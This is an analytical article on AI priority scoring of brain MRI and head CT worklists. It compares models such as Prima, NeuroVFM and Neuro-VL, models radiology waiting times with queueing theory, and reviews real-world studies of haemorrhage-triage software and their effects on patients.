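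Doctors working from reports and the reasons for the scans counted 13% of the January exams as urgent, while Prima's table assigned the high level to 25% of its test exams. The two shares are not directly comparable, because nearly half of the January exams were CT scans and the doctors were looking for findings that called for escalation or intervention. But CT is common in emergencies, so including it probably did not lower the doctors' share. The comparison also supports the suspicion that Prima's high level includes many patients who could wait.

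### Why 92.6% and 0.69 are not comparable

Prima's 0.69 can't be compared directly with the 93% result, because a correlation is not a percentage of correct answers. The counts from the one-week test give a correlation of 0.87 between the doctors' decisions and the reference levels, but this isn't directly comparable with Prima's 0.69 either, because the tests were different. The one-week test had only two levels, and its reference answers came from doctors who could treat a known, stable finding as non-urgent. Prima had to match three levels from a table that may rate such a finding as high. The January result also includes CT scans, the reason for the scan and a final decision by doctors, none of which were part of Prima's urgency test.

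To compare the models fairly, the laboratory would have to run Prima on the 601 MRI exams from January and use the same reference levels. It could choose a threshold for Prima's score that flagged as many exams as NeuroVFM did, then count the urgent cases each model missed. Prima would still be at a disadvantage because its score does not account for the reason for the scan, but a hospital choosing between the two would have to accept that difference too.

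### Neuro-VL

The laboratory's newest model, Neuro-VL, can compare a scan with earlier ones and answer questions about it. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 900,000 MRI and CT exams. Their main tests cover where an abnormality is, what it looks like, what disease it is and how to report it. The sample outputs include an assessment of urgency, but the main tests do not measure it, so there is no triage figure to compare with those for Prima or NeuroVFM.

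The reference answers for these tests came from radiologists' reports and from existing annotations in public datasets. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family turned the reports into multiple-choice questions. Across 17 combinations of task and dataset, Neuro-VL scored on average 15.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4, 16.9 higher than Google's Gemma 4 and 23.0 higher than NeuroVFM.

On these averages, GPT-5.4 is about seven points ahead of NeuroVFM, although the older GPT-5 was far behind it in January's triage test. The format may explain some of this reversal. NeuroVFM can only write a list of findings, so GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions for it from that list, and any detail missing from the list was lost. But general-purpose models have also improved, and NeuroVFM's triage lead over GPT-5 may not hold against newer ones.

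Zhao and colleagues also tested Neuro-VL on pairs of exams from the same patient. It correctly answered 87.5% of the questions about changes in the findings and 96.9% of those about the course of the disease, compared with 81.6% and 86.5% for GPT-5.4. A model that can compare exams could give a growing haematoma a higher triage priority than a shrinking one, which Prima cannot do from a single exam.

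The team also tested the models with misleading information, pairing 320 normal exams with clinical histories that suggested disease, for example by describing symptoms or findings on an earlier scan. Neuro-VL avoided reporting a significant abnormality in 94.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the type of history, and GPT-5.4 did so in 73.4% to 89.1%. In one case, GPT-5.4 described a collection of pus on a normal MRI when the history mentioned fever and neurological symptoms. A triage tool that uses the doctor's request could make the same mistake and move a normal scan ahead of others.

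## How a priority score would change the radiologists' reading order

If a hospital sorted its worklist by priority score, patients with high scores would get their reports sooner and the others would wait longer, because the radiologists would still read the same number of exams per day. How much each group's wait changes depends on how busy the department is, how many exams it moves forward and how often the score is wrong.

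### How hospitals sort worklists now

Most worklists sort exams first by order class, which the referring doctor chooses when requesting the scan. "Stat", meaning "immediately", is usually the highest class and "routine" the lowest. Many hospitals also put emergency patients and inpatients ahead of outpatients. Within a class, radiologists mostly read exams in order of arrival, unless a doctor calls to ask for one to be read right away.

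The rules can produce very different waits in the same hospital. *Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks* (Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues, 2021) describes two London hospital trusts that must report inpatient head MRIs on the day of the scan, every day of the year. In 2018, their outpatients waited an average of 9 to 31 days for a report, depending on the trust and whether the scan was abnormal.

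None of these rules depends on the images, so an outpatient with a slow bleed gets the same priority as an outpatient with a normal scan.

### Where a score could enter

The simplest way to use a score is to change the order class of every exam above a threshold. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* describes a neural network for head CT scans that moved 60 patients from "routine" to "stat" after it flagged a possible haemorrhage. This approach fits existing software and habits, but the upgraded exams compete with those that doctors ordered as stat. At Michigan, about 20 of the 81 brain MRIs a day were rated "high". If all of them joined the stat class, a patient with a suspected stroke could wait behind several patients with old, stable haematomas.

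A hospital could avoid this by keeping the classes and using the score only to sort exams within each one. A wrong score could then never put a routine exam ahead of a stat request. But the outpatient with the slow bleed would still wait behind every inpatient, so this rule helps least the patients whose doctors suspected nothing.

Software could also re-sort the whole list whenever a scan finishes. *Computational Approaches for Acute Traumatic Brain Injury Image Recognition* describes a simulation in which Titano and colleagues did this for head CTs, ordering them by urgency instead of time of completion. The most cautious option is to show the score next to each exam and let the radiologist decide what to open next.

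If the software re-sorts the list by score alone, an exam with a low score can stay at the bottom indefinitely while new ones keep overtaking it. A hospital can prevent this by letting the rank rise with time, for example

*R* = *S* + *t*/*T*

where *S* is the priority score, *t* is the time the exam has waited and *T* is a constant the hospital chooses. If *T* is five days, an exam with a score of 0.1 overtakes a new exam with a score of 0.9 after four days. A small *T* makes the list almost chronological, and a large one makes it depend almost entirely on the score.

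The hospital must also decide whether small differences in score should affect the reading order. Wood and colleagues sorted exams by predicted class, normal or abnormal, and by time already spent in the queue. They did not sort by predicted probability, because obvious but less urgent abnormalities would then have moved ahead of urgent ones that are hard to recognise. Prima's score is meant to reflect urgency, but it has a similar weakness. A large old haematoma, which the study's table rates as high, could get a higher score than a small new stroke because the classifier assigns it a higher probability. Reading all exams above a threshold in order of arrival would avoid this.

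A low score should probably never move a stat request down, since the report on a normal scan can be urgent too.

### A queue with one radiologist

Queueing theory can be used to estimate how much waiting a score would save. Suppose one radiologist reads exams around the clock and takes 20 minutes per exam on average, so the reading rate *μ* is 3 exams an hour. Exams arrive at random at an average rate *λ* of 2.7 an hour. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The radiologist is busy 90% of the time (*ρ* = *λ*/*μ* = 0.9).

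If the radiologist reads the exams in order of arrival, the average wait before reading starts is

*W* = *ρ* / (*μ* − *λ*) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 hours

The wait is long even though the radiologist is idle 10% of the time, because exams arrive unevenly. When several arrive close together, a queue forms, and with so little spare capacity it takes hours to clear.

Now suppose software flags 10% of the exams, and the radiologist always takes a flagged exam next but finishes the current one first. When an exam arrives, the radiologist is busy with a probability of 90%, and with exponential reading times the current exam will take another 20 minutes on average. This gives an average delay of

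*W*₀ = 0.9 × 20 = 18 minutes

A flagged exam waits for this and for any flagged exams already in the queue. Flagged exams take up a share *ρ*₁ = 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the radiologist's time, and those already waiting add *ρ*₁*W*₁ of reading time on average. So *W*₁ = *W*₀ + *ρ*₁*W*₁, which gives

*W*₁ = *W*₀ / (1 − *ρ*₁) = 18 / 0.91 ≈ 20 minutes

An unflagged exam must also wait for the unflagged exams ahead of it and for flagged ones that arrive in the meantime. Its average wait is

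*W*₂ = *W*₀ / [(1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*)] = 18 / (0.91 × 0.1) ≈ 198 minutes

Radiologists read each flagged exam 160 minutes sooner and each of the others 18 minutes later. Because there are nine times as many others, the average wait stays at about 180 minutes (10% of 20 plus 90% of 198). Sorting moves waiting time from some patients to others without adding reading capacity. This is still worthwhile if the flagged patients are the ones whom delay harms most.

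The result so far assumes that the software flags exactly the urgent exams. Suppose that 10% of exams are urgent and the software still flags 10% of all exams, but it misses 20% of the urgent ones and flags harmless ones in their place. The average wait for urgent exams is then

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 198 ≈ 55 minutes

With the software, urgent patients wait an average of about 56 minutes instead of 180. Four in five wait 20 minutes, but the fifth waits 198, which is 18 minutes longer than without the software.

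The gain also shrinks as the software flags more exams:

| Share of exams flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 180 minutes |
| 10% | 20 minutes | 198 minutes |
| 25% | 23 minutes | 232 minutes |
| 59% | 38 minutes | 384 minutes |

The last two rows use the shares from Prima's test year, in which 25% of exams had the level "high" and 59% had "medium" or "high". Flagged patients wait only three minutes longer when 25% of exams are flagged than when 10% are, but the wait for urgent patients the software misses rises to almost four hours. A broader definition of urgency therefore mainly hurts the urgent patients it leaves out.

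The total wait stays the same only if flagged and unflagged exams take equally long to read. If flagged exams take 38 minutes on average and the others 18, the overall average is still 20 minutes. But reading the flagged exams first raises the average wait from 196 to 215 minutes, because many short exams now wait for a few long ones. Abnormal scans often take longer to read and report, so triage by urgency may slightly increase the average wait. A department would minimise the average wait by reading the quickest exams first, which would often be the normal ones.

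### Busy and quiet departments

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises triage software for sale, extended this model in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). They added emergency requests that go ahead of everything else, a second radiologist and different reading times for diseased and healthy patients. They checked their formulas by simulating about 2,000 patients in each of 200 runs.

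In Thompson and colleagues' model, the radiologist interrupts the current exam as soon as a more urgent one arrives and returns to it later. With the numbers from the example above, flagged exams would wait 2 minutes instead of 20, and the other exams would wait about 200 minutes. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists may prefer to finish the exam they are reading, but they chose this rule because the makers of many such devices assume it.

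The paper models a typical device with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%, assuming that 10% of patients are diseased and each exam takes 10 minutes to read. With one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, diseased patients wait about 36 minutes less on average. (Elsewhere the paper gives about an hour for nearly the same setting, but this can't be right, because the average wait without the device is only 40 minutes.) The saving drops to about 2 minutes in a quiet clinic, where the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and it is also smaller with two radiologists than with one, because fewer exams are waiting to be reordered.

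The device saved about as much time when half of all exams were emergency requests as when none were, probably because emergencies delay the other exams by a similar amount whether or not the device is used.

Thompson and colleagues also estimated that the best setting of the device would help about 11% of patients with a stroke from a blocked large artery. They based this on an earlier analysis in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes saved. The estimate assumes that every minute saved in the queue brings treatment forward by a minute. But an earlier report may not change when treatment starts if the stroke team looks at the images itself or the operating room isn't ready.

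Thompson and colleagues' model covers one disease, with a yes-or-no flag. Prima's score covers many diseases, which makes it harder to decide whose scan should be read first. Thompson and colleagues note that they would need a new measure for a queue with several urgent diseases, since moving one patient forward can delay another with a different emergency.

### A simulation with London brain scans

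In a study published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2022, Wood and colleagues tested triage on the actual queues of two London trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. Their neural network used one T2-weighted sequence and the patient's age to classify each head MRI as normal or abnormal. They trained it on 43,754 scans, using labels that a language model had derived from radiologists' reports. Its AUROC was 94.3% on 800 scans that neuroradiologists had labelled from the images.

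Their definition of "abnormal" was narrower than the one Gauriau and colleagues used. A finding usually counted only if it would lead to treatment or a discussion among specialists. For example, they counted small vessel disease as abnormal only if it was moderate or severe. Even so, half of the outpatient scans at Guy's and St Thomas' and two thirds of those at King's were abnormal.

The simulation went through all 4,861 outpatient exams from 2018 one day at a time. Each day, the program added that day's scans to the queue, with those the network classified as abnormal ahead of those it classified as normal. It then removed as many exams from the front of the queue as the radiologists had reported that day in 2018. The team left out inpatients because the same-day rule already kept their waits short.

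| Trust | Type of scan | Actual average wait | Simulated average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy's and St Thomas' | Abnormal | 28 days | 14 days |
| Guy's and St Thomas' | Normal | 31 days | 36 days |
| King's College Hospital | Abnormal | 9 days | 5 days |
| King's College Hospital | Normal | 10 days | 15 days |

The team repeated the simulation 1,000 times with random priorities to test whether chance could explain the improvement for abnormal scans. The improvement was statistically significant at both trusts (*p* < 0.001).

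In the simulation for Guy's and St Thomas', the average wait fell by 14 days to 14 for abnormal scans and rose by only 5 days to 36 for normal ones. The average across all scans fell from about 29.5 days to 25. Sorting alone can't shorten the overall average if the radiologists report the same exams at the same daily rate. The averages may leave out scans that were still unread at the end of the year, most of which would have been normal, or the simulated queue may have been shorter at the start of the year than the real one. If abnormal scans had waited 14 days and the overall average had stayed at 29.5, normal scans would have waited about 45 days instead of 36.

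The averages also don't show how much the waits varied. The standard deviation for normal scans at Guy's and St Thomas' rose from 21 to 40 days, so some of those patients would have waited for months. Patients whose abnormal scans the network mistook for normal would have faced the same waits. About 88% of the mistakes involved findings that vary in degree, such as small vessel disease or loss of brain volume, and the team considered these mistakes unlikely to harm patients. The remaining mistakes matter more, because a scan with a missed tumour would move to the slow part of the queue.

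Wood and colleagues asked patients and charities whether they would accept longer waits for normal results. Of 30 people, 29 strongly agreed that patients with abnormal scans should move ahead in the queue, and one agreed. All 12 staff members they asked also strongly agreed. But the question was about patients who turn out to have nothing wrong, so the answers don't show how people would feel about a longer wait caused by a mistake.

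The simulation provides evidence that triage can shorten waits in a real outpatient queue. A tool like Prima could improve on this by ranking abnormal scans by urgency, because a patient with a fresh bleed would still have waited with everyone else whose scan was abnormal. The team considered adding an emergency category but expected only a modest benefit, since British hospitals must report emergency MRIs within 24 hours. But that rule applies only when a doctor has already requested the scan as an emergency. An outpatient with an unexpected bleed would have waited about two weeks on average at Guy's and St Thomas', even with the network in use.

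### Waiting times at Michigan

The average turnaround time at Michigan rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than 2.25 days in 2024, according to Lyu and colleagues. It has risen every year since 2019, along with the number of scans. At 81 exams a day, an average turnaround of 2.25 days means about 180 brain MRIs are waiting for a finished report at any moment.

Waiting times are strongly skewed, so most patients probably wait less than the average. Exams that took more than two days account for most of the total waiting time. For example, if 90 patients wait half a day and ten wait a week, the average is 1.15 days, and the ten account for 70 of the 115 days of waiting. Some of the longest waits may be less dangerous than they seem, because Lyu and colleagues counted the time until the final report. A radiologist who sees a haemorrhage may telephone the doctor or write a preliminary report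 well before that.

For a rough estimate, suppose exams now wait 54 hours on average, and a score gets the 25% rated "high" reported within 4 hours. If radiologists read as many exams as before and each exam takes equally long to read, the other 75% must then wait about 71 hours. If the score moved only the most urgent 10% forward, the others would wait just under 60 hours. The real gain for urgent exams would be smaller, because many of them already have a high order class and wait far less than 54 hours.

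### Rural patients and weekend scans

Lyu and colleagues found that patients from sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely as those from urban areas to wait a week for their report. The difference was largest in northwest Michigan and the Upper Peninsula, the remote northern part of the state. Patients scanned on a weekend were twice as likely to wait three days or more, and those scanned on public holidays also waited longer.

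These comparisons are odds ratios from a Fisher exact test, which compares two groups without adjusting for other differences between them. People who live near the hospital may be more likely to arrive through its emergency department, while those from far away may mostly come for planned scans. Suppose 10% of outpatient exams take a week and no other exams do. If 40% of local patients and 95% of distant ones are outpatients, then 4% of local patients and 9.5% of distant ones wait a week, an odds ratio of about 2.5, even though the radiologists treated everyone in the same class alike. Distant patients may also have had their scans at affiliated hospitals, where the images could take longer to reach the right reader.

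Whether a priority score could help rural patients depends on why they wait longer. If they wait longer because most of their exams are routine, radiologists could use the score to find the urgent ones. If the delay occurs before the exam reaches the worklist, sorting the worklist will not shorten it.

### Whether Prima could narrow these gaps

Lyu and colleagues claimed in both preprints, but not in the journal abstract, that Prima can help reduce such gaps. Their reasoning also applies to other triage tools. Prima takes only seconds per exam for every patient, so the researchers tested whether it is also equally accurate for everyone.

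They used a standard called equalised opportunity, under which a model should have the same sensitivity in every group. For a group *G*, they calculated

disparity = sensitivity in *G* − sensitivity in the whole population

The researchers drew 200 patients at random from the group and 200 patients with matching diagnoses from the whole population, compared the two sensitivities, and repeated this 20 times. They treated a difference of less than 10 percentage points as clinically unimportant. Prima showed no statistically significant disadvantage for patients from any region, from sparsely populated areas, or scanned on weekends or holidays. The only significant difference they mention in their other comparisons was for patients aged 34 to 61.

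This is a useful result, because a tool that often missed strokes in rural patients could make their situation worse. But the test measured how well Prima recognises diagnoses, not whether urgent exams from each group get high priority scores. For example, if rural patients were more often scanned on older machines that produced blurrier images, Prima might still recognise their haemorrhages but with less confidence, and their exams would rank lower.

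A 10-point difference in sensitivity would also affect waiting times more than its size suggests. In the example with one radiologist, urgent patients wait 55 minutes on average if the software catches 80% of them and 73 minutes, a third longer, if it catches 70%.

Prima's speed does not support the claim either, because turnaround time ends with the radiologist's report, which Prima doesn't write. A score produced in three seconds can affect how soon a radiologist opens the exam, but reading the exam still takes just as long. The three seconds would replace the wait for a report only if doctors acted on Prima's output before a radiologist confirmed it. The automatic alerts that Fromson describes could work this way.

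Even a perfectly fair score could widen the gap in average waits between groups of patients. Suppose that local and rural patients share the queue from the example in equal numbers, and all wait 180 minutes at first. If 15% of the local exams and 5% of the rural ones are urgent, and the software flags exactly those, the average wait falls to 171 minutes for local patients and rises to 189 for rural ones, but urgent patients from both groups wait only 20 minutes. A hospital should therefore compare the waits of equally urgent patients, because the averages alone would suggest that the software had harmed rural patients, although it had helped those who needed it most.

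The case for Prima is stronger for weekend scans. If fewer radiologists work on Saturdays while exams keep arriving, the department is busy and short-staffed, the conditions in which Thompson and colleagues found the largest time savings. A score could help the radiologist on duty choose which exams can't wait until Monday. But if nobody reads routine MRIs at the weekend, reordering them has no effect before Monday morning, and the hospital would need an alert to call someone in.

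Vikas Gulani, who chairs Michigan's radiology department and co-wrote the study, told Fromson that hospitals with limited resources need new technology to improve access to radiology. A priority score might help a small rural hospital decide which scans to send to a distant neuroradiologist first. The hospital would still need a neuroradiologist to read them, and the Michigan study did not test Prima's urgency scores at a hospital of this kind.

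### Evidence that would support the claim

Lyu and colleagues already have Prima's score for every exam in the test year, so they could start by counting how many urgent exams from each group would fall below a given threshold. The reference answers should come from doctors who know whether a finding is new, since the study's table may rate a shrinking haematoma as high urgency. If rural patients have more planned check-ups, such errors would affect them differently from local patients.

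They could then run a simulation like the one in London, using the times at which Michigan's scans and reports were finished. Each simulated day would have only as many reports as the radiologists completed that day, so weekends would keep their lower capacity. The simulation should also keep the existing order classes, because otherwise the early reading of stat exams, which radiologists already read first, would be counted as a benefit of Prima. They should report waits separately for urgent and non-urgent patients, by region and for weekends and weekdays, including the share of patients who waited more than a week. The claim would gain support if the waits of urgent rural patients moved closer to those of urgent local patients and few people in either group ended up waiting much longer.

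A simulation can't show whether radiologists would follow the new order or whether earlier reports would lead to earlier treatment. To find out, a hospital would have to let the score move some exams in the real worklist and compare them with exams that kept their usual place. The laboratory's silent test of NeuroVFM did not make this comparison either.

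## What happened when hospitals let AI reorder head scans

As of December 2026, no published trial has used priority scores from Prima or the laboratory's later models in a live worklist. Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL, the newest of them, on stored exams. They have begun a study of how clinicians work with it and plan to test it prospectively.

The nearest evidence comes from software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. CT is usually the first scan for an emergency patient with a head injury or suspected stroke, because it takes only minutes and fresh blood shows up white on it. Hospitals have used such software routinely for years but have very little comparable experience with brain MRI. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, covers 16 studies. Only three examined how the software performed in clinical use,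 and all three were about bleeding on CT.

### Studies from 2026

The largest recent study covers more than 20,000 emergency visits at the University of Washington. *AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study from what appears to be a conference presentation. The turnaround time was 201 minutes with the software and 214 minutes without it, a reduction of 6%. The software detected 79.3% of the bleeds and left 94.2% of the scans without bleeds unflagged.

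Patients with a flagged scan reached a hospital bed after a median of 423.5 minutes, compared with 523 minutes for the others. Yesil attributes this difference directly to faster reading, but the flagged patients probably had a bleed and the others probably did not, so a hospital would admit the flagged patients sooner even without software. It would be fairer to compare patients with bleeds before and after the hospital introduced the software. The summary includes no results on deaths or disability.

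Singapore General Hospital uses a tool called iScreen, which takes about six minutes per scan. It texts the neuroradiologist and the treating doctor about each suspected bleed, according to *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* (Yap, 2026). The neuroradiologist is then expected to look at that scan before the rest of the queue. The share of bleeds that took more than an hour to report fell from 14.6% to 5%. The hospital scans about 50 heads a day and finds bleeding in about 10% of them, so late reports would fall from roughly five a week to two.

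The hospital measured a sensitivity of 93.1% on 3,475 scans from November and December 2025, which means iScreen missed 6.9% of the scans that showed bleeding. Yap takes that 6.9% to be false alarms, but sensitivity only counts scans that show bleeding. If 10% of the 3,475 scans showed bleeding, iScreen missed about 24. Nobody received a text message about those patients, and the article does not include how long they waited or how any of the patients fared.

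A third study comes from a teleradiology network, whose radiologists read scans sent from several emergency departments. *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) compared 283 patients from June 2020, before the network had the AI software, with 289 from June 2021. The mean turnaround time fell by 26.6 minutes. The researchers measured delays and accuracy but not patient outcomes. Three of the seven authors work for the software's maker.

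Reordering probably does not explain most of that gain. The average time from a scan's arrival in the archive to its assessment fell by 13.7 minutes overall and by 31.4 minutes for scans with bleeding. Since only 12% of the patients had a bleed, radiologists must have assessed the other scans about 11 minutes sooner on average too, whereas moving bleeds to the front of a queue would delay those scans. The radiologists may have read faster with a negative AI result on the screen, or the network may have been better staffed in June 2021 than in the first months of the pandemic. The 31-minute gain for patients with bleeds was not statistically significant, as there were only about 35 of them in each period.

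The study with the sorting method most like Prima's used chest X-rays. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) describes a test at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where software sorted the X-rays into several urgency levels. Radiologists reported the urgent ones sooner than when they read in order of arrival. However, they read the same X-rays both ways, which is not how a department normally works, and only 28 cases were critical. The software also helped write the reports, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that help from the effect of sorting.

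### Earlier trials

Hospitals rarely choose at random which scans to flag, but the University of Rochester did so for two weeks. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020) describe the trial in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*. Software from the company Aidoc analyzed 620 consecutive head CTs of emergency patients and inpatients and found suspected bleeding in 122. About half of these, chosen at random, were flagged in the radiologists' worklist. The rest had no flag, so the radiologists could not tell them from scans that the software considered negative.

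The first report reached the clinicians after an average of 73 minutes for the 66 flagged scans and 132 minutes for the other 56. Randomisation makes it unlikely that staffing or the mix of patients caused the difference, but the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 143 and 193 minutes. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 121 minutes for the time saved. Wismüller and Stockmaster called the result significant using a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. The usual two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.06. The study did not track patients' outcomes.

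In *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of presenting the same kind of result in one neuroradiology department. At first, each suspected bleed appeared in a pop-up window on a side monitor. Later, the worklist marked the scan, and finally the software moved it up the list. Neither the pop-up nor the mark shortened the wait. When the software moved scans up the list, the wait was about three minutes shorter for scans with suspected bleeding than for those without, and the difference was largest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine.

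The best-known negative result comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Savage and colleagues (2024) studied 9,954 head CTs for *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. Radiologists worked without the AI software's results from 12 May to 30 June 2021 and with them, shown in a pop-up window, from 30 September to 4 December. The average turnaround time for scans with bleeding did not improve and was slightly longer with the software, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*. The radiologists did not become more accurate either. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* quotes the team's finding that radiologists alone detected bleeding better than the software alone.

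The University Hospital of Basel had a similar experience with software that showed an alert on the radiologist's workstation but didn't reorder the worklist. Yee describes the study, by Muhannad Seyam and colleagues, in *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*. Reports took about an hour both before and after the hospital introduced the software, and the time until the treating doctor was told about a bleed differed by only seven minutes.

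### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because some software reorders the list and some only alerts the radiologist. A radiologist who sees a pop-up has to interrupt the current scan to find and open the flagged one, and may well decide to finish first. If the software has already moved the flagged scan to the top, the radiologist opens it next as usual. The results from Birmingham and Basel fit this explanation, and O'Neill and colleagues saw the difference within a single department. The Rochester result fits less well, because a mark in the worklist seemed to be enough there. But that result came from only 122 scans, so chance may have exaggerated the gain.

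The length of the queue probably matters more. Software can't save a patient more time than the patient would have waited, and some emergency departments read head CTs almost immediately. Aidoc's *AI driven triage of intracranial hemorrhage on ED head CT* describes a year of daytime scans from three hospitals, where the turnaround time was under 16 minutes even for unflagged scans. In contrast, the 2024 systematic review includes a study of non-urgent CTs in which the median time for flagged scans fell from 512 to 19 minutes.

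| Scans | Comparison | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent CTs in the 2024 review | Without and with the software's flag | 512 → 19 |
| Emergency patients and inpatients, Rochester | Flag off and flag on, at random | 132 → 73 |
| Emergency patients, University of Washington | Without and with the software | 214 → 201 |
| Emergency patients, three hospitals | No suspected bleed and new bleed | 15.7 → 12.9 |

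The Washington result shows that a long turnaround does not guarantee a large gain. A flag only shortens the wait before someone opens the scan, but turnaround time can also include the reading, the dictation and a senior radiologist's approval of the report. If most of the 214 minutes came after the scan was opened, the software could have saved little time.

Queues also vary over the day and the week. Radiologist Raza Mushtaq says in Diagnostic Imaging's *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (2026) that a weekend shift may begin with 60 to 70 cases waiting. A tool may save hours on a Saturday morning but be of little use on a Tuesday afternoon, and a weekly average would hide that difference.

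How much sooner a flagged scan is read also depends on how urgent doctors have already marked their requests. If nearly all emergency head CTs are marked stat, radiologists read them soon anyway, and a flag can only move a scan ahead of other stat scans. Ginat (2021) measured how long 8,723 head CTs waited before a radiologist first opened them. According to Aidoc, whose software he used, radiologists opened flagged scans sooner than unflagged ones by 604 minutes for outpatients and 38 minutes for inpatients. There was no significant difference for emergency patients.

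These figures share a weakness with those from the three hospitals, because flagged and unflagged patients differ in more than the flag. An outpatient with a bleed is more likely to have worrying symptoms, so the referring doctor may phone the radiologist, and such calls may account for some of the 604 minutes. But doctors could also have phoned about emergency patients and inpatients, so the pattern across the three groups is harder to attribute to phone calls than the size of the gain is.

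False alarms use up part of the time that flags save. In Rochester, 17 of the 122 suspected bleeds were false alarms. The share could be much higher with the accuracy measured at the University of Washington. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, the software would flag 79 of those 100 and 52 of the other 900, so about two in five flags would be wrong. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that triage software can slow radiology down because radiologists have to check which detections are real.

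### Whether patients did better

A few researchers have studied what happened to patients after the report. Healio's *Use of AI software led to improved outcomes* (2023) covers a study by Dmitry Kotovich and colleagues, who compared patients with brain bleeds before and after a hospital introduced triage software. After the change, significantly fewer died within 30 days and within 120 days. Survival is the outcome that matters most, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other improvements in care. The software may also have helped radiologists find small bleeds they would have missed before. Adding these milder cases to the second group would lower its death rate even if nobody's treatment had changed.

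*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Petry and colleagues of 1,718 patients with bleeding, whose average hospital stay fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days after a hospital began using Aidoc's software to sort its worklist. It is hard to see how getting a report minutes or even an hour earlier could shorten the average stay by more than a day. The researchers also followed patients with hip fractures. If their stays became shorter too, something in the hospital other than the software was probably the cause.

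Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage*, studied software that marked unread head CTs as likely to show a bleed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* states that their report turnaround time fell from 67 to 59 minutes and the stay in the emergency department fell from 471 to 425 minutes. Finishing reports eight minutes faster can't account for much of a 46-minute reduction in the stay, so other changes must have contributed.

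There is more evidence on software that detects a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team directly. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which the team received the alert 22 minutes sooner and began the procedure to remove the clot 23 minutes sooner. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* (2025) combines the results of several studies of one such product. Treatment was faster, but the change in deaths was not statistically significant (relative risk 0.72, 95% interval 0.37 to 1.41). Patients treated where the software was in use were 1.31 times as likely to be living independently after 90 days (0.97 to 1.75). Both intervals are consistent with a substantial benefit or with none.

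Almost no studies have measured harm to patients whose scans were moved back in the queue, so the account of the benefits is incomplete. The 2024 systematic review found two studies in which software sorted scans before a radiologist had read them. Neither measured how long unflagged scans were delayed or what happened to patients whose bleeds the software missed.

### What carries over to MRI

Queues for brain MRI are longer than those for emergency CT, so they leave much more room for improvement. Michigan's average turnaround time was more than two days, and some groups of outpatients in the London hospitals waited about a month. Wood and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which only 2% of British radiology departments could keep up with their reporting within contracted hours. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) covers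 an analysis of 2.9 million outpatient scans of all types in the United States under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The time from scan to interpretation rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024.

More MRI patients than CT patients are outpatients, the group with by far the largest difference in Ginat's study. Hospitals are also least likely to have marked outpatient exams as urgent. If the pattern from CT holds, a priority score would help most with a routine MRI that shows an unexpected bleed, and little with one that the stroke team is already waiting for.

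Such exams may be rare, however. Many patients with a sudden bleed have a CT first, so their doctors already know about it before the MRI. Aidoc's three-hospital study categorized follow-up scans of known bleeds separately, because correctly flagging one adds no new information. Prima's priority score can't make this distinction, because it is based on the current exam alone. If flagged MRIs were read many hours sooner, most of the time saved could therefore be for patients who didn't need a faster read.

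Prima's signal is also much less specific than a CT flag. When software detects only bleeding, the radiologist knows what to check for, and some products display the suspicious image, so checking may take seconds. A high priority score from Prima could be due to a haematoma, an abscess, a tumour or any other finding rated as high in the study's table. The radiologist would have to look through about 25 sequences without knowing what to look for. A hospital could show Prima's most likely diagnoses next to the score, but a separate classifier produces them, and they won't always explain why the score is high.

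There would also be more alerts. Singapore General Hospital finds about five bleeds a day, and a text message for each is manageable. At Michigan, about 20 brain MRIs a day were rated "high", and many of those patients could have waited. A message for every one would soon annoy the doctors. Moving the exams up the worklist is less intrusive and, judging by the study by O'Neill and colleagues, may also work better than an alert that leaves the order unchanged.

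Prima's broad score has one advantage over software for a single emergency, which is that it ranks patients with different conditions on one scale. A CT tool that only looks for blood doesn't help a patient with an abscess, and may even delay that patient's report by moving bleeds ahead of it. Accurate ranking matters more with MRI than with CT, because the longer queues allow larger gains but also longer delays when the ranking is wrong. In the three hospitals with a turnaround time of about 15 minutes, a missed bleed would wait a little longer than usual. In Michigan's MRI queue, where the wait already averages more than two days, moving a quarter of the exams to the front could add most of a day for the rest.

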